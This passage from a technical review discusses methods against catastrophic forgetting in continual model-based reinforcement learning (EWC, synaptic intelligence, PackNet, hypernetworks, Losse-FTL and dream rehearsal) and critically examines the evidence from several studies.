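Replay and rehearsal protect old predictions by training on them again. Other methods restrict the update itself. Some limit how far the network's weights can change, or freeze some of the weights. Others calculate the weights from running totals over all past experience, so old data keeps its influence after the agent has discarded it.

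### Elastic weight consolidation

*Elastic weight consolidation* (EWC) makes it harder to change the weights that an old task depends on. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed it for a network that has learned task A and now trains on task B. The network minimises

$$\ell_B(w)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(w_i-a_i)^2$$

where $\ell_B$ is the ordinary loss on the new task, $w_i$ is the current value of weight $i$, $a_i$ is its value at the end of task A, and λ sets how much the old task counts. The penalty acts like a spring that pulls each weight back to its old value, and $F_i$ is the spring's stiffness. When Kirkpatrick and colleagues gave every spring the same stiffness, a network that had learned one digit-recognition task could not properly learn the next.

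$F_i$ is a diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix. *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) gives it as

$$F_i=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(y\mid x,w)}{\partial w_i}\right)^2\right]$$

$F_i$ measures how strongly a small change in weight $i$ affects the probability the model assigns to the old data. Near a minimum of the old loss, it also estimates how steeply that loss rises as the weight moves away. The agent calculates $F_i$ when a task ends and can then delete the data. A small sample may be enough. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) used 200 images from CIFAR-10, a standard image set. A Dreamer-style model has no simple likelihood to differentiate, but *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that a tractable bound can replace it in models with latent variables.

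The two-weight example shows what the diagonal leaves out. After training on input A, (1, 1), the weights are (0.5, 0.5). If the targets carry random noise with a variance of 1, both weights have a stiffness of 1. The model then trains on input B, (1, 0), with a target of 2. With λ at 1, EWC ends at (1.25, 0.5) and predicts 1.75 at A, where the target is 1, and 1.25 at B. Raising λ reduces the error at A but increases the error at B by the same amount, so the two errors always add up to 1.5.

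Yet the weights (2, −1) fit both inputs. Reaching them requires raising the first weight by 1.5 and lowering the second by 1.5, which leaves the prediction at A unchanged. The full Fisher matrix, [[1, 1], [1, 1]], would not penalise this move because its penalty depends only on the sum of the two changes, which is zero. The diagonal penalises each change separately. But a full matrix for a model with 200 million weights would have $4\times10^{16}$ entries, so EWC keeps only the diagonal.

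Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on sets of ten Atari games, with a model-free agent that returned to each game several times. They capped the score on each game at 1, which represented human-level play. Without EWC, the agent's total score across the ten games stayed below 1. With EWC, it learned several games, though it scored less than ten separate agents would have. The agent also had a module that inferred the current game, a few weights specific to each game, and a separate replay buffer for each game.

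The researchers then checked the stiffness estimates $F_i$ by adding noise to the weights of an agent trained on one game. Noise weighted by the inverse of $F_i$, which falls mostly on weights with low $F_i$, did less harm than noise spread evenly, so the estimates were informative. But noise in directions that the Fisher estimate rated as having no effect did just as much harm as the inverse-weighted noise. EWC was overconfident that some weights did not matter, and the researchers considered this its likely main limitation.

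### When the latent state has to move

Preserving old predictions with EWC is harder in a world model, because the encoder and prediction heads have to change together. In the earlier example, living-room training moved the encoder's code for a kitchen image from 2 to 3, so the reward head's weight had to fall from 0.5 to 1/3 to keep the predicted reward at 1. The table shows EWC's penalty before and after the head adjusts, treating the encoder as a single weight and the image as an input of 1.

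| Encoder weight | Head weight | Predicted kitchen reward | EWC penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.125λ |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.181λ |

The stiffness is 0.25 for the encoder's weight and 4 for the head's. The penalty is larger if the head adjusts to keep the kitchen prediction correct than if it stays fixed and the prediction goes wrong. EWC therefore discourages the adjustment that would preserve the old prediction.

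EWC was the weakest protective method in the robot-arm benchmark by Zhou and colleagues. It retained less than PackNet, which freezes weights, and world models trained with it learned the final task less well than models that started from scratch. The final task recombined earlier skills, and Zhou and colleagues explain that EWC could not change the weights holding those skills to recombine them. The benchmark also freezes each old task's heads, so the heads could not have adjusted to a changed latent state.

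In the 20-episode tests by Sun and colleagues, EWC did better than unprotected training on four of the eight new tasks and worse on the other four.

### Synaptic intelligence and PackNet

*Synaptic intelligence* (SI) uses the same kind of penalty but estimates each weight's importance during training. At every step, it multiplies the weight's gradient by the change in the weight, which approximates how much that weight reduced the loss. It sums these amounts over the task and divides by the square of the weight's overall change, plus a small constant. In the two-weight example, training on A lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0, and each weight accounts for half of the reduction. Both therefore get the same importance, so SI has the same difficulty as EWC in finding (2, −1).

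*PackNet* sets aside part of the network for each task. In the version Zhou and colleagues tested, the agent finishes a task and then freezes the most useful 25% of the weights that are still free. The rest are available for the next task. To make predictions for task 3, the model uses the weights frozen for tasks 1, 2 and 3 and ignores everything added later. New training therefore cannot alter an old prediction, provided the agent knows which task it is doing.

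PackNet brought forgetting close to zero on the benchmark, but it learned the final task somewhat more slowly than plain fine-tuning or replay. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to shrinking capacity. If each task takes a quarter of the remaining free weights, 32% of the weights are free after four tasks, 5.6% after ten and 0.3% after twenty. Because the weights for old tasks are frozen, PackNet also cannot correct its old predictions when the robot itself changes, for example when a motor in its arm weakens.

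### A network that generates world models

*Continual Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Hypernetworks* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2020) introduced HyperCRL, which gives each task its own dynamics model without storing one network per task. It uses a *hypernetwork*, a network that outputs the weights of another network. The hypernetwork takes ten learned numbers, the task's *embedding*, and produces all the weights of a small dynamics model. A planner then uses that model with a known reward function.

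In the two-weight example, a hypernetwork could output (0.5, 0.5) for A's embedding and (2, 0.5) for B's. Each set of weights is correct for its own task, though neither fits both inputs. This also works when the same push has different effects in different tasks, so that no single model would fit them all.

The hypernetwork can itself forget, so its loss on task $t$ has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_t=\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}}(\Theta_t,e_t)+\frac{\beta}{t-1}\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}\left\|H_{\Theta_{t-1}}(e_i)-H_{\Theta_t}(e_i)\right\|^2$$

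The first part is the prediction error on the current task's data. In the second, $H_{\Theta_{t-1}}$ is a frozen copy of the hypernetwork from the end of the previous task, and $e_i$ is the embedding of an old task. The current hypernetwork must still produce nearly the same weights for every old embedding. This is a compact form of rehearsal, in which ten stored numbers replace all the generated examples of a task.

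Huang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot arm in three settings of five sequential tasks each. The arm pushed blocks whose weight was unevenly distributed, opened doors with different handles, and slid one block into another, whose friction changed between tasks. The table shows the percentage of reward on earlier tasks that remained at the end, with standard deviations over four runs.

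| Training method | Pushing | Doors | Sliding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernetwork | 102 ± 6 | 100 ± 26 | 96 ± 22 |
| All past data | 106 ± 20 | 68 ± 45 | 113 ± 16 |
| Stored sample of 1% | 55 ± 23 | 22 ± 24 | 73 ± 21 |
| Synaptic intelligence | 79 ± 16 | 4 ± 24 | 75 ± 15 |
| EWC | 4 ± 5 | 7 ± 22 | 15 ± 12 |
| Fine-tuning | 3 ± 4 | 4 ± 23 | −6 ± 5 |

The hypernetwork retained almost everything it had learned. In the door setting, where some handles turned in opposite directions, it retained more than a network that trained on all past data. The other methods had a separate output layer for each task but shared the rest of the network, whereas the hypernetwork could change every layer. Huang and colleagues attribute its advantage to this flexibility. Its size may also have helped, because the hypernetwork was at least ten times as large as the dynamics model it produced.

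EWC failed here in the opposite way from how it failed in Zhou and colleagues' robot-arm benchmark. On the pushing tasks, it learned new blocks slightly better than a model trained from scratch (112%) but kept only 4% of its reward on old ones. The penalty may have been too weak, or the stiffness estimates may have been too small. If a simulator's outcomes contain no noise and the model already predicts them well, the gradients in the formula for $F_i$ are close to zero.

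HyperCRL needs a signal when the task changes, so that it can save a copy and start a new embedding. It also needs a way to choose the right embedding when an old task returns. Huang and colleagues suggest that the agent could detect changes itself, but did not test this. They also found that hypernetworks were often sensitive to their random starting weights, and left images to future work. In the pushing experiments, the hypernetwork's last hidden layer had 50 units, so it needed 50 weights for each weight it produced. At that ratio, a world model with 200 million weights would need a hypernetwork with 10 billion.

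In 2025, Liu and colleagues objected to this design's separate buffers and embeddings for each task and built an agent that has neither. The modular model PWM, which Zhou and colleagues adapted in 2026, still has separate dynamics networks for each task. Its frozen encoder let it forget far less than TD-MPC2, and with that encoder it learned the final task about as well, with a forward-transfer score of 36.18 against TD-MPC2's 38.11.

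PWM reused its frozen networks from earlier tasks. On a task that combined two earlier kinds of bin, the old networks alone performed almost as well as the full model, while the new networks alone did poorly. But PWM's router uses one fixed mixture of networks for each task, so it cannot shift from the drawer-opening networks to the block-lifting networks partway through. This may explain why its mixtures did not match the structure of tasks with several stages.

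### Refitting to everything without storing it

*Follow-The-Leader* is a rule from the theory of online learning. Before each prediction, the learner switches to the weights with the lowest total loss on all the data so far. A neural network can only approximate this, by retraining on its whole history, whereas a linear model can do it exactly from two running totals.

Liu and colleagues built a world model on this principle in 2024, called Losse-FTL, and their 2025 online agent uses a version of it for planning. The model turns a state and action $x$ into a long list of features $\phi(x)$ by a fixed rule that never trains. A linear layer $W$ then predicts the change in the state, $\phi(x)^\top W$. Let each row of Φ hold the features of one past input, and let the same row of $Y$ hold the change that followed. The best weights minimise

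$$\|\Phi W-Y\|^2+\varepsilon\|W\|^2$$

The second term, the *ridge* penalty, keeps the weights small. At the minimum the derivative with respect to $W$ is zero:

$$2\Phi^\top(\Phi W-Y)+2\varepsilon W=0$$

Rearranging gives

$$W=(M+\varepsilon I)^{-1}N,\qquad M=\Phi^\top\Phi=\sum_i\phi(x_i)\phi(x_i)^\top,\qquad N=\Phi^\top Y=\sum_i\phi(x_i)\,y_i^\top$$

The weights depend on past observations only through $M$ and $N$. The agent adds each new observation's contribution to both totals and can then discard the observation. The totals take up the same amount of memory however long the agent runs, and they don't depend on the order of the data.

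In the two-weight example, the features are just the two inputs. Input A contributes [[1, 1], [1, 1]] to $M$ and (1, 1) to $N$. Input B, with its target of 2, contributes [[1, 0], [0, 0]] and (2, 0). The totals are

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad N=\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix},\qquad M^{-1}N=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2\\-1\end{pmatrix}$$

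The model reaches the weights (2, −1) after seeing each input once, whereas gradient training approached them only by alternating between A and B indefinitely. A small ridge penalty of ε = 0.005, the value used in the 2025 experiments, changes the predictions slightly, to 1.005 at A and 1.985 at B.

### Making the refit cheap

A linear model needs many features to represent a robot's dynamics. The method first multiplies the state and action by fixed random numbers, then places each result on a grid. If a result of 1.7 falls between the grid marks 1 and 2, the feature for mark 1 is 0.3, the feature for mark 2 is 0.7, and the grid's other features are zero. The 2025 agent uses 300 two-dimensional grids of 9 by 9 marks, giving 24,300 features. At most 1,200 of them are non-zero for any input.

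Solving for all 24,300 rows of weights after every movement would be slow. The agent therefore updates only the rows whose features are active in the latest observation. Write $s$ for the active features and $\bar s$ for the rest. Holding the inactive weights fixed and minimising the same total loss over the active ones gives

$$W_s=(M_{ss}+\varepsilon I)^{-1}\left(N_s-M_{s\bar s}W_{\bar s}\right)$$

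The matrix to solve is now 1,200 by 1,200. Because the work grows with the cube of the matrix's width, this step takes about 8,300 times less computation than the full solution. The time it takes also stays constant as the agent takes more steps.

The ridge penalty matters most at the beginning. After one observation, $M_{ss}$ describes a single point and has no inverse, and many sets of weights fit it perfectly. In the two-weight example, any two weights that add up to 1 fit input A. Liu and colleagues prove that the penalty makes the solution unique.

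The method reduces computation, but at this scale it does not save memory. The full matrix $M$ has 590 million entries and takes 2.4 gigabytes at four bytes each. One transition in Continual Bench takes 56 numbers, so the same space would hold about 10.5 million transitions. A whole run of the benchmark has at most 300,000 steps, so storing every transition would take less than 3% of that space.

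### Is the model immune to forgetting?

Liu and colleagues describe their world model as "immune to forgetting by construction". This is true of an exact refit in the sense that old data always stays in the totals, but old predictions can still become less accurate. Suppose the model's only input feature is 1 in both the kitchen and the living room, but the target is 1 in the kitchen and 2 in the living room. After ten days in the kitchen, the model predicts 1. After 30 more days in the living room, the best fit to all the data is 1.75, so the kitchen prediction has got worse even though the model weighs every observation equally.

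Finer grids make this less likely. Liu and colleagues found that 5 marks per side fitted Continual Bench slightly too loosely, while 7, 9 and 11 all worked well. Nearly all the weights were in use by the end of training, but the agent could still learn because each refit adjusts weights already in use.

The totals are also hard to correct. If a motor weakens, the old transitions are wrong, but the agent has added them into $M$ and $N$ and can no longer separate them. A buffer with local forgetting could delete them one by one.

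The sparse update also does not reach the best joint fit straight away. In the two-weight example, input B activates only the first weight, so the second keeps the value it had after training on A. The table compares an exact refit with the sparse update when B arrives repeatedly, with a negligible ridge penalty.

| Data so far | Exact refit: prediction at A | Sparse update: weights | Sparse update: prediction at A |
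|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |
| A, then B once | 1 | (1.25, 0.5) | 1.75 |
| A, then B 10 times | 1 | (1.86, 0.5) | 2.36 |
| A, then B 100 times | 1 | (1.99, 0.5) | 2.49 |
| The same, then A again | 1 | (2, −1) | 1 |

With the sparse update, the prediction at A drifts towards 2.5, the same wrong value that gradient training produced. But $M$ and $N$ still contain the information needed to correct it. Returning to A once activates both weights and restores the correct prediction. An agent that could not return to A could instead solve for all its weights at once from the totals, perhaps overnight.

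This example exaggerates the danger, because A and B share one of only two features. With 300 grids, a kitchen input and a living-room input may share few active features, so updates in one room would barely affect predictions in the other. That fits the online agent's results in Continual Bench, where its errors on old tasks barely changed.

Sparse features alone did not prevent forgetting. In the 2024 experiments, Liu and colleagues trained the same features by gradient descent on the drifting stream of sine-curve examples. The model still forgot until they gave it 9,000 features, with only 40 active at a time. Losse-FTL did not forget even with much coarser grids. On six single-task control problems, agents using Losse-FTL matched or outperformed agents that retrained neural world models on all past data, except where Losse-FTL was limited by the kinds of input it could handle.

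### What the theorem proves

Liu and colleagues support the sparse update with a theorem about *regret*. Here, regret is the model's total squared error, with each prediction made before the outcome is known, minus the total error of the best fixed weights. (Continual Bench uses the same word for lost task success.) After $T$ steps, the theorem limits regret to

$$\varepsilon c_W^2+\frac{5}{\varepsilon}\left(K^2r^2+1\right)c_y^2\,D\,(\ln T+1)$$

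where $D$ is the number of features and $K$ the number active at once. The constants $c_W$ and $c_y$ limit the size of the weights and of the state changes, and $r$, which is at least 1, depends on how active and inactive features are related. Since $\ln T$ grows much more slowly than $T$, the average regret per step tends to zero.

An update can have low regret and still forget, because regret counts only the errors made on inputs as they arrive. In the two-weight example, suppose A arrives once and B arrives at every step after that. The best fixed weights make no error, so the sparse update's regret equals its total squared error, which stays below 4.7 even as its prediction at A approaches 2.5.

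The theorem also rests on an assumption that a useful model can hardly meet. At every step $t$, and for every possible input $x$, it requires

$$\left\|\phi(x)\phi(x)^\top-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\phi(x_i)\phi(x_i)^\top\right\|\le\frac{\varepsilon}{t}$$

Liu and colleagues interpret this condition as requiring the feature statistics to settle down as data accumulates, and they say it holds in practice if the agent explores close to what it has already seen. A robot that moves from the kitchen to the living room does not explore this way. But the condition is stricter than their description suggests. If every input has to be within $\varepsilon/t$ of the same average, then the feature products of any two inputs can differ by at most $2\varepsilon/t$. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.005, that is 0.00001 after 1,000 steps. For two inputs with no active features in common, the difference on the 2025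 agent's grids is at least 75. The condition could hold forever only if all inputs had identical features, and then the model could not tell them apart.

Another assumption is that every component of every state change is zero or positive, but a robot arm that moves both left and right produces changes of both signs. Adding a constant to all the targets could fix this.

Even if all the assumptions held, the limit would be too loose to explain the results. With the agent's settings and 300,000 steps, it comes to at least $4.8\times10^{14}\,c_y^2$, while a model that always predicted no movement would have a total squared error of at most $3\times10^5\,c_y^2$. The evidence that the sparse update retains old predictions therefore comes from the experiments. The exact refit has firmer support, since Liu and colleagues cite standard results showing that it has logarithmic regret in linear regression.

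### From state vectors to images

Continual Bench describes the world with 26 numbers. To test the features on larger inputs, Liu and colleagues used them to remove noise from small patches of handwritten digits. They trained the output layer by gradient descent, so the experiment tested the features but not the refit. The table gives the errors in the paper's units.

| Pixels in the patch | 9 | 16 | 25 | 36 | 49 |
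|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sparse features | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Neural network | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

The fixed features did better on small patches, equally well at 36 pixels and worse at 49. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels is much larger, with 12,288 values. More grids might help, since this test allowed only 80 active features, but the trend is unfavourable. The 2024 paper lists images and the simulated humanoid robot as untested, and the 2025 paper still limits the method to states of moderate size. The 2025 paper also says that the model does not represent uncertainty, so it could not represent that a closed cupboard might or might not contain a mug.

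Liu and colleagues suggest using a pretrained network to compress images into suitable features. The network would have to stay frozen because $M$ and $N$ are sums of features. If it later represented the kitchen differently, the old sums would no longer match the new features, and the agent could not recalculate them because it has discarded the images. A Dreamer-style memory vector would have to come from a frozen network for the same reason.

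A frozen encoder is useful only if it can already distinguish whatever the robot will encounter. PWM's encoder could do this only because it had trained on future tasks. Zhou and colleagues list finding a stable encoder without that advantage as an open problem. They propose next trying a general-purpose image encoder such as DINOv2, which might work but is still untested in their benchmark.

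## If the world model remembers, does the agent?

Replay, rehearsal and protected updates all aim to keep a world model accurate about old tasks. Much of this work assumes that if the model stays accurate, the agent will retain its behaviour on those tasks. Yang and colleagues state this as a hypothesis in their WMAR paper. They expected the latent state to change during training, but considered this "not an issue" because the actor can always train on more imagined rollouts. Kessler and colleagues likewise write that training the policy inside the model ensures that the policy generalises to environments the agent has already seen. Both teams measured only returns, so they did not check the model's accuracy separately.

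In July 2026, Nijjer tested the world model and the actor separately. With unlimited replay, the world model passed nearly every test of retention on an old task, but the actor could no longer do that task reliably.

### Four tasks and an unlimited buffer

The agent was DreamerV3, with 17 million parameters in the world model and 1.8 million in the actor. It learned four MiniGrid tasks in a row from small images: fetching a key to open a door (DoorKey), finding the gap in a wall (SimpleCrossing), finding the gap in a strip of lava (LavaGap) and passing through two connected rooms (MultiRoom). The replay buffer never discarded anything.

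Every 2,000 steps, Nijjer ran ten test episodes on each task the agent had trained on so far. The agent moved to the next task once all of these tasks had scored at least 0.6 in three consecutive rounds of testing, or after 150,000 steps on the current task. A chain of tasks passed if every task averaged at least 0.6 over the last three rounds. Nijjer ran each main experiment with three random seeds and recorded the pass marks and predictions in advance.

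All three chains failed on SimpleCrossing, which finished at 0.35, 0.51 and 0.25. DoorKey stayed at about 0.96, LavaGap at about 0.94 and MultiRoom between 0.79 and 0.82. Replay therefore protected two of the three older tasks, and the claim that the actor forgets depends on the third, SimpleCrossing.

The stopping rule makes this failure more convincing. A chain stops and passes once the agent scores 0.6 on every task in three consecutive rounds of tests during the last phase. A failing agent must therefore have trained on MultiRoom for the full 150,000 steps without meeting that standard in about 75 rounds.

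### What the world model kept

Nijjer then tested the components of each final agent on stored episodes from old tasks and compared them with copies saved at the end of earlier phases. For the reward head, the measure was

$$D = \text{mean predicted reward at success steps} - \text{mean predicted reward at zero-reward steps}$$

A head that had forgotten where the goal was would predict similar rewards at both kinds of step, so $D$ would be near zero.

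| Component | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reward head | Final $D$ on SimpleCrossing, divided by $D$ just after learning it | 0.99, 1.06 and 1.01 |
| Reward head | $D$ on recent episodes by the deteriorated actor, compared with selected old episodes | 0.87 and 0.90 |
| Critic | Average value of old-task states | Rose from 0.84 to 0.91 |
| Continuation head | Telling real endings from other steps | 0.95 to 1.0 |
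| Latent state | How strongly old action preferences survive when the final encoder processes old images | −0.25, compared with 4.5 and 2.7 on more stable tasks |

Nijjer had predicted that the reward head would forget selectively, but the first row refutes this. The second row shows that the reward head still worked when the actor failed, predicting no false rewards even in states that successful episodes never visit.

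The critic's result is less reassuring, because its estimates should fall when the actor gets worse. If the tested states included SimpleCrossing, where the average return had fallen to 0.37, a value of 0.91 was probably an overestimate.

The last row shows that the latent state shifted. The reward and continuation heads adjusted to the shift, but the actor lagged behind even though it also kept training.

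In these tests, each component received latent states encoded from real images, so none of the tests measured how well the model predicted the next state. The recovery experiment provides evidence about that, because the actor had to learn from imagined rollouts.

### Freezing one part at a time

Freezing the actor did not prevent forgetting when Nijjer tried it with two tasks and no replay. The agent's score on the first task fell to 0, 0 and 0.07, because the encoder kept changing the latent states that the frozen actor received.

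Freezing the world model prevented the agent from learning the second task at all, because the frozen model could simulate only the first. Nijjer ended this experiment early, after one seed, and treats the result as a rough indication.

Frozen actors did better when replay kept the encoder trained on old tasks. In another version, the agent saved a copy of its actor after each of the four tasks, and a router chose which copy to use by comparing latent codes. Three of five chains passed. On SimpleCrossing the saved actor averaged 0.62, so close to the pass mark that two agents switched between pass and fail when Nijjer retested them. A saved copy also cannot get better after the agent saves it.

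### Teaching the skill again

For the recovery experiment, Nijjer froze the whole world model at the end of each failed chain and retrained only the actor, entirely on imagined rollouts that started from stored SimpleCrossing states. One set of actors used Dreamer's normal reinforcement learning. The other used *self-imitation*, in which the current actor produced a batch of imagined rollouts, the frozen model scored them, and the actor learned to repeat the actions in the top quarter.

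The two updates are closely related. Leaving out scaling and Dreamer's bonus for varied actions, they change the actor's weights in the directions

$$\text{reinforcement: } \sum_t (R_t^\lambda - v_t)\,\nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t) \qquad\quad \text{imitation: } \sum_{t\,\in\,\text{top quarter}} \nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$$

Imitation gives every action in a selected rollout a weight of one and all other actions a weight of zero, whereas reinforcement learning can give an action a negative weight.

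Reinforcement learning did not restore the skill in any of the three runs after 20,000 updates. One actor reached 0.84 but fell back to 0.38, and another never got above 0.57. The third dropped to 0, and its score on another task fell to 0.08. Imitation passed the recovery mark of 0.75 in all three runs, after 2,000, 3,500 and 7,500 updates, without damaging the other tasks. Scores rose from 0.38 to 0.85, from 0.66 to 0.92 and from 0.66 to 0.85.

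This is the strongest evidence that the world model still contained what the actor needed. An actor could hardly have relearned the route from rollouts with walls and gaps in the wrong places. But two of the three actors began at 0.66, already above the 0.6 that counted as a pass in the chain, so only one had a large loss to recover from. The reinforcement run that reached 0.84 also passed the recovery mark, but it failed because it did not stay above it.

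Both methods used the same model and stored starting states, but each actor generated its own rollouts. The imagined data therefore diverged as soon as the actors did, although Nijjer describes it as identical for both methods.

### Dream rehearsal

Nijjer turned the recovery method into a way to prevent the loss, called *dream rehearsal*. While the agent learns a new task, it repeats these steps:

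1. Train the world model, critic and actor for 2,000 environment steps in the usual way, with full replay.
2. Pick an earlier task and draw a batch of states from its stored episodes.
3. Let the current actor continue from each state for 15 imagined steps.
4. Score every imagined rollout with the reward head, continuation head and critic.
5. Train the actor to repeat the actions in the top quarter.
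6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until each earlier task has had 50 such updates.

DRAGO and other forms of generative rehearsal use generated data to preserve the model, whereas here ordinary replay does that and the generated data is used to preserve the actor. The agent needs no extra networks, and rehearsal added about 15% to the computation with four tasks. But the number of rehearsal updates grows with every task. The eighth task needs 350 for every 2,000 steps, and a hundredth would need 4,950.

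The method is not fully task-agnostic, although Nijjer says that it needs no task labels. The actor receives no labels, but the agent stores each task's episodes in a separate library and rehearses each library in turn, so it has to know when one task ends and the next begins.

### How to score an imagined rollout

The first version of dream rehearsal passed all three four-task chains, but performance on LavaGap was unstable. After learning LavaGap, the agent reached 0.6 in only 27%, 19% and 42% of the tests, yet it finished above 0.6 every time. This is probably because the last phase ends as soon as the agent does well on all the tasks at once for three rounds. A pass in these experiments does not guarantee steady performance.

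The instability came from the way the agent scored its rollouts. A LavaGap episode lasts about ten steps, but each rollout ran for 15, and 99.7% reached an ending before the last step. The agent added the predicted rewards to the critic's value for the final latent state, even if the imagined episode had already ended. The model had never trained on anything after an ending, so these values were meaningless. Between 10% and 38% of the rollouts the actor imitated on this task went into the lava.

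The obvious correction was to reduce each reward and the final value by the chance that the episode had ended. This caused the opposite error on longer tasks. Reaching the goal ends the episode, so the correction also removed the reward for reaching it. A rollout that never reached the goal ranked higher because it kept the critic's optimistic estimate. When Nijjer tried to restore SimpleCrossing with this scorer, the actor's return stayed at 0.

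The final rule, *realized-first* scoring, avoids both errors. It first adds up the reward $E$ that the rollout earns by the time it ends:

$$E=p_0r_0+\gamma p_1r_1+\dots+\gamma^{14}p_{14}r_{14}$$

Here $r_t$ is the predicted reward, and $p_t$ is the probability that the episode is still running when it gets to step $t$. The reward at the final step of an episode therefore counts, and nothing after it does. The rule then adds the critic's value $V$ for the last state, in case the episode is still running, and a bonus $b$:

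$$\text{score}=E+\gamma^{15}p_{15}V(s_{15})+b$$

The bonus is 10 if $E$ is above 0.3 and 0 otherwise, so any rollout that earns enough reward ranks above those that only seem likely to earn it.

The table applies the three rules to invented rollouts with a discount factor of 0.99. The critic's values after an episode ends are meaningless; here they are 0 for the goal and 1 for the lava.

| Imagined rollout | First scorer | Attempted correction | Realized-first |
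|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal at step 10, reward 0.9 | 0.81 | About 0 | 10.81 |
| Wanders for 15 steps, critic's final value 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Enters the lava at step 5 | 0.86 | 0 | 0 |

Only the last rule ranks the successful rollout first. With it, the agent met the target on LavaGap in 95%, 100% and 67% of tests, and all three chains still passed. Nijjer also reports that the rule perfectly separated good rollouts from bad in an offline check. This is weaker evidence, because the check defined a good rollout by its imagined outcome, which is nearly what the rule measures.

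The principle comes from earlier work on self-imitation with real episodes, where an agent copies an action only if its return exceeded the critic's estimate. The threshold of 0.3 suits MiniGrid, where a success brings a single reward of at most 1. A task with many small rewards would need a different threshold. The rule also has to rely on the critic whenever the goal is more than 15 steps away.

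Fang and colleagues had a similar problem with a much larger model of robot video and actions. The model could not detect when a task was complete, so its generated rollouts continued with aimless movement. They used a separate vision-language model to cut each rollout where the task was completed, and kept the rollouts whose actions best matched the video. The robot's final success rate on one set of tasks was 94.0% with both steps and 70.8% without the cuts.

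### Is imagination necessary?

A simpler way to protect the actor is to train it to imitate the real episodes already in the buffer, as CLEAR does for model-free agents. Nijjer compared the two methods with equal numbers of updates, using only real episodes with a return above 0.05.

| Method | Mean final score on SimpleCrossing | Four-task chains that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Replay alone | 0.37 | 0 of 3 |
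| Saved actors with a router | 0.62 | 3 of 5 |
| Replay and imitation of real episodes | 0.684 | 3 of 3 |
| Replay and dream rehearsal | 0.815 | 3 of 3 |

Imitating real episodes was enough to pass every chain and accounts for about 70% of the improvement over replay alone, so most of the benefit comes from giving the actor something to imitate. Imagined rollouts may help more because they start with what the current actor would do, so they can show it how to succeed from states it now reaches. The comparison also favoured dream rehearsal because its actor copied only the best quarter of the rollouts, while the actor that imitated real episodes copied slow successes along with fast ones. Selecting real episodes more strictly might narrow the gap.

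The size of the extra benefit is uncertain. Dream rehearsal scored 0.868, 0.751 and 0.825, and imitation of real episodes scored 0.630, 0.678 and 0.743. Nijjer gives a 95% bootstrap interval of 0.073 to 0.238 for the average difference, but its endpoints are just the smallest and largest of the three differences. Because all three are positive, resampling them can't produce an interval that includes zero. A standard t-interval for the same data does include zero, running from −0.10 to 0.36.

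### Eight tasks

Nijjer then added four more tasks to the chain: LavaCrossing, DistShift, a larger DoorKey and Unlock. All three agents passed all eight tasks, and the lowest final score was 0.740. Performance on the early tasks did not weaken as rehearsal covered more tasks, although Nijjer had expected it to.

SimpleCrossing even finished higher than in the four-task chain, at 0.943, 0.919 and 0.876. Nijjer declines to interpret this because the two experiments differed in several ways. Learning LavaCrossing may have refreshed the older skill, because its layout is much the same as SimpleCrossing's, with lava in place of walls.

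Nijjer tested only dream rehearsal on the eight-task chain, because replay alone had already failed with four tasks. But imitation of real episodes had passed with four, so the results do not show whether dream rehearsal is still better with eight. The added tasks were also ones the agent could learn alone within the time limit.

### Why Continual-Dreamer looked better

Kessler and colleagues used much the same method, a Dreamer agent with a large buffer, on three MiniGrid tasks. Average forgetting was −0.11, which means old tasks improved slightly, though the standard deviation over 20 runs was 0.30.

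Part of the contrast comes from how the two studies define success. The final scores of Nijjer's failed agents average about 0.77 over the four tasks, higher than the average performance of 0.72 in the earlier study. The tasks differ, so the higher average does not mean those agents were better, but it shows how an average can hide the loss of one skill. Kessler and colleagues also saw some forgetting in the learning curve for their first task, a larger version of DoorKey.

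The task sequences differed too. In the earlier study, only LavaCrossing came after SimpleCrossing, and its similar layout may have helped the agent keep the skill. In Nijjer's chain, the agent went on to LavaGap and MultiRoom. The earlier agents also used DreamerV2 and trained for 750,000 steps on every task, at least five times as long as Nijjer's. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

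### How far does the finding reach?

The result applies only to agents that replay old data. Nijjer found that without replay, the agent completely overwrote its representation of the first task. This fits model-free studies in which fine-tuning erased pretrained skills. The world model is still the first thing to protect when a buffer has discarded an old task.

The evidence comes from small gridworlds, one model size and one task order per chain length. Three seeds is a small sample, especially since Nijjer notes that two runs with the same seed can turn out quite differently. Dream rehearsal also keeps every raw episode, so it doesn't reduce the storage and privacy problems of replay.

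No independent replication appears to have been published by early December 2026. Fang and colleagues cite the study but did not rerun it. Their own component tests suggested the same conclusion, but they used a model trained without replay.

Tharwat and colleagues provide the closest independent evidence, from robot-arm tasks. They kept the world model and the robot policy frozen and trained a small module to steer the policy by choosing the random noise from which it generates actions. When the module learned eight new tasks in sequence, its success rate on each fell by an average of 78.3 percentage points after it moved on. Using the world model to simulate old tasks, and penalising the module for departing from its earlier behaviour on them, reduced the average drop to 8.3 points.

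In the first case, the module had no practice on old tasks, so its forgetting is less surprising than that of Nijjer's actor. The result still confirms that an intact world model does not preserve old behaviour unless the agent uses it to do so. The method stored only about 400 images, the opening frames of old tasks, which suggests that rehearsal can start from much less than a full record. But a world model that was still learning would need its own replay.

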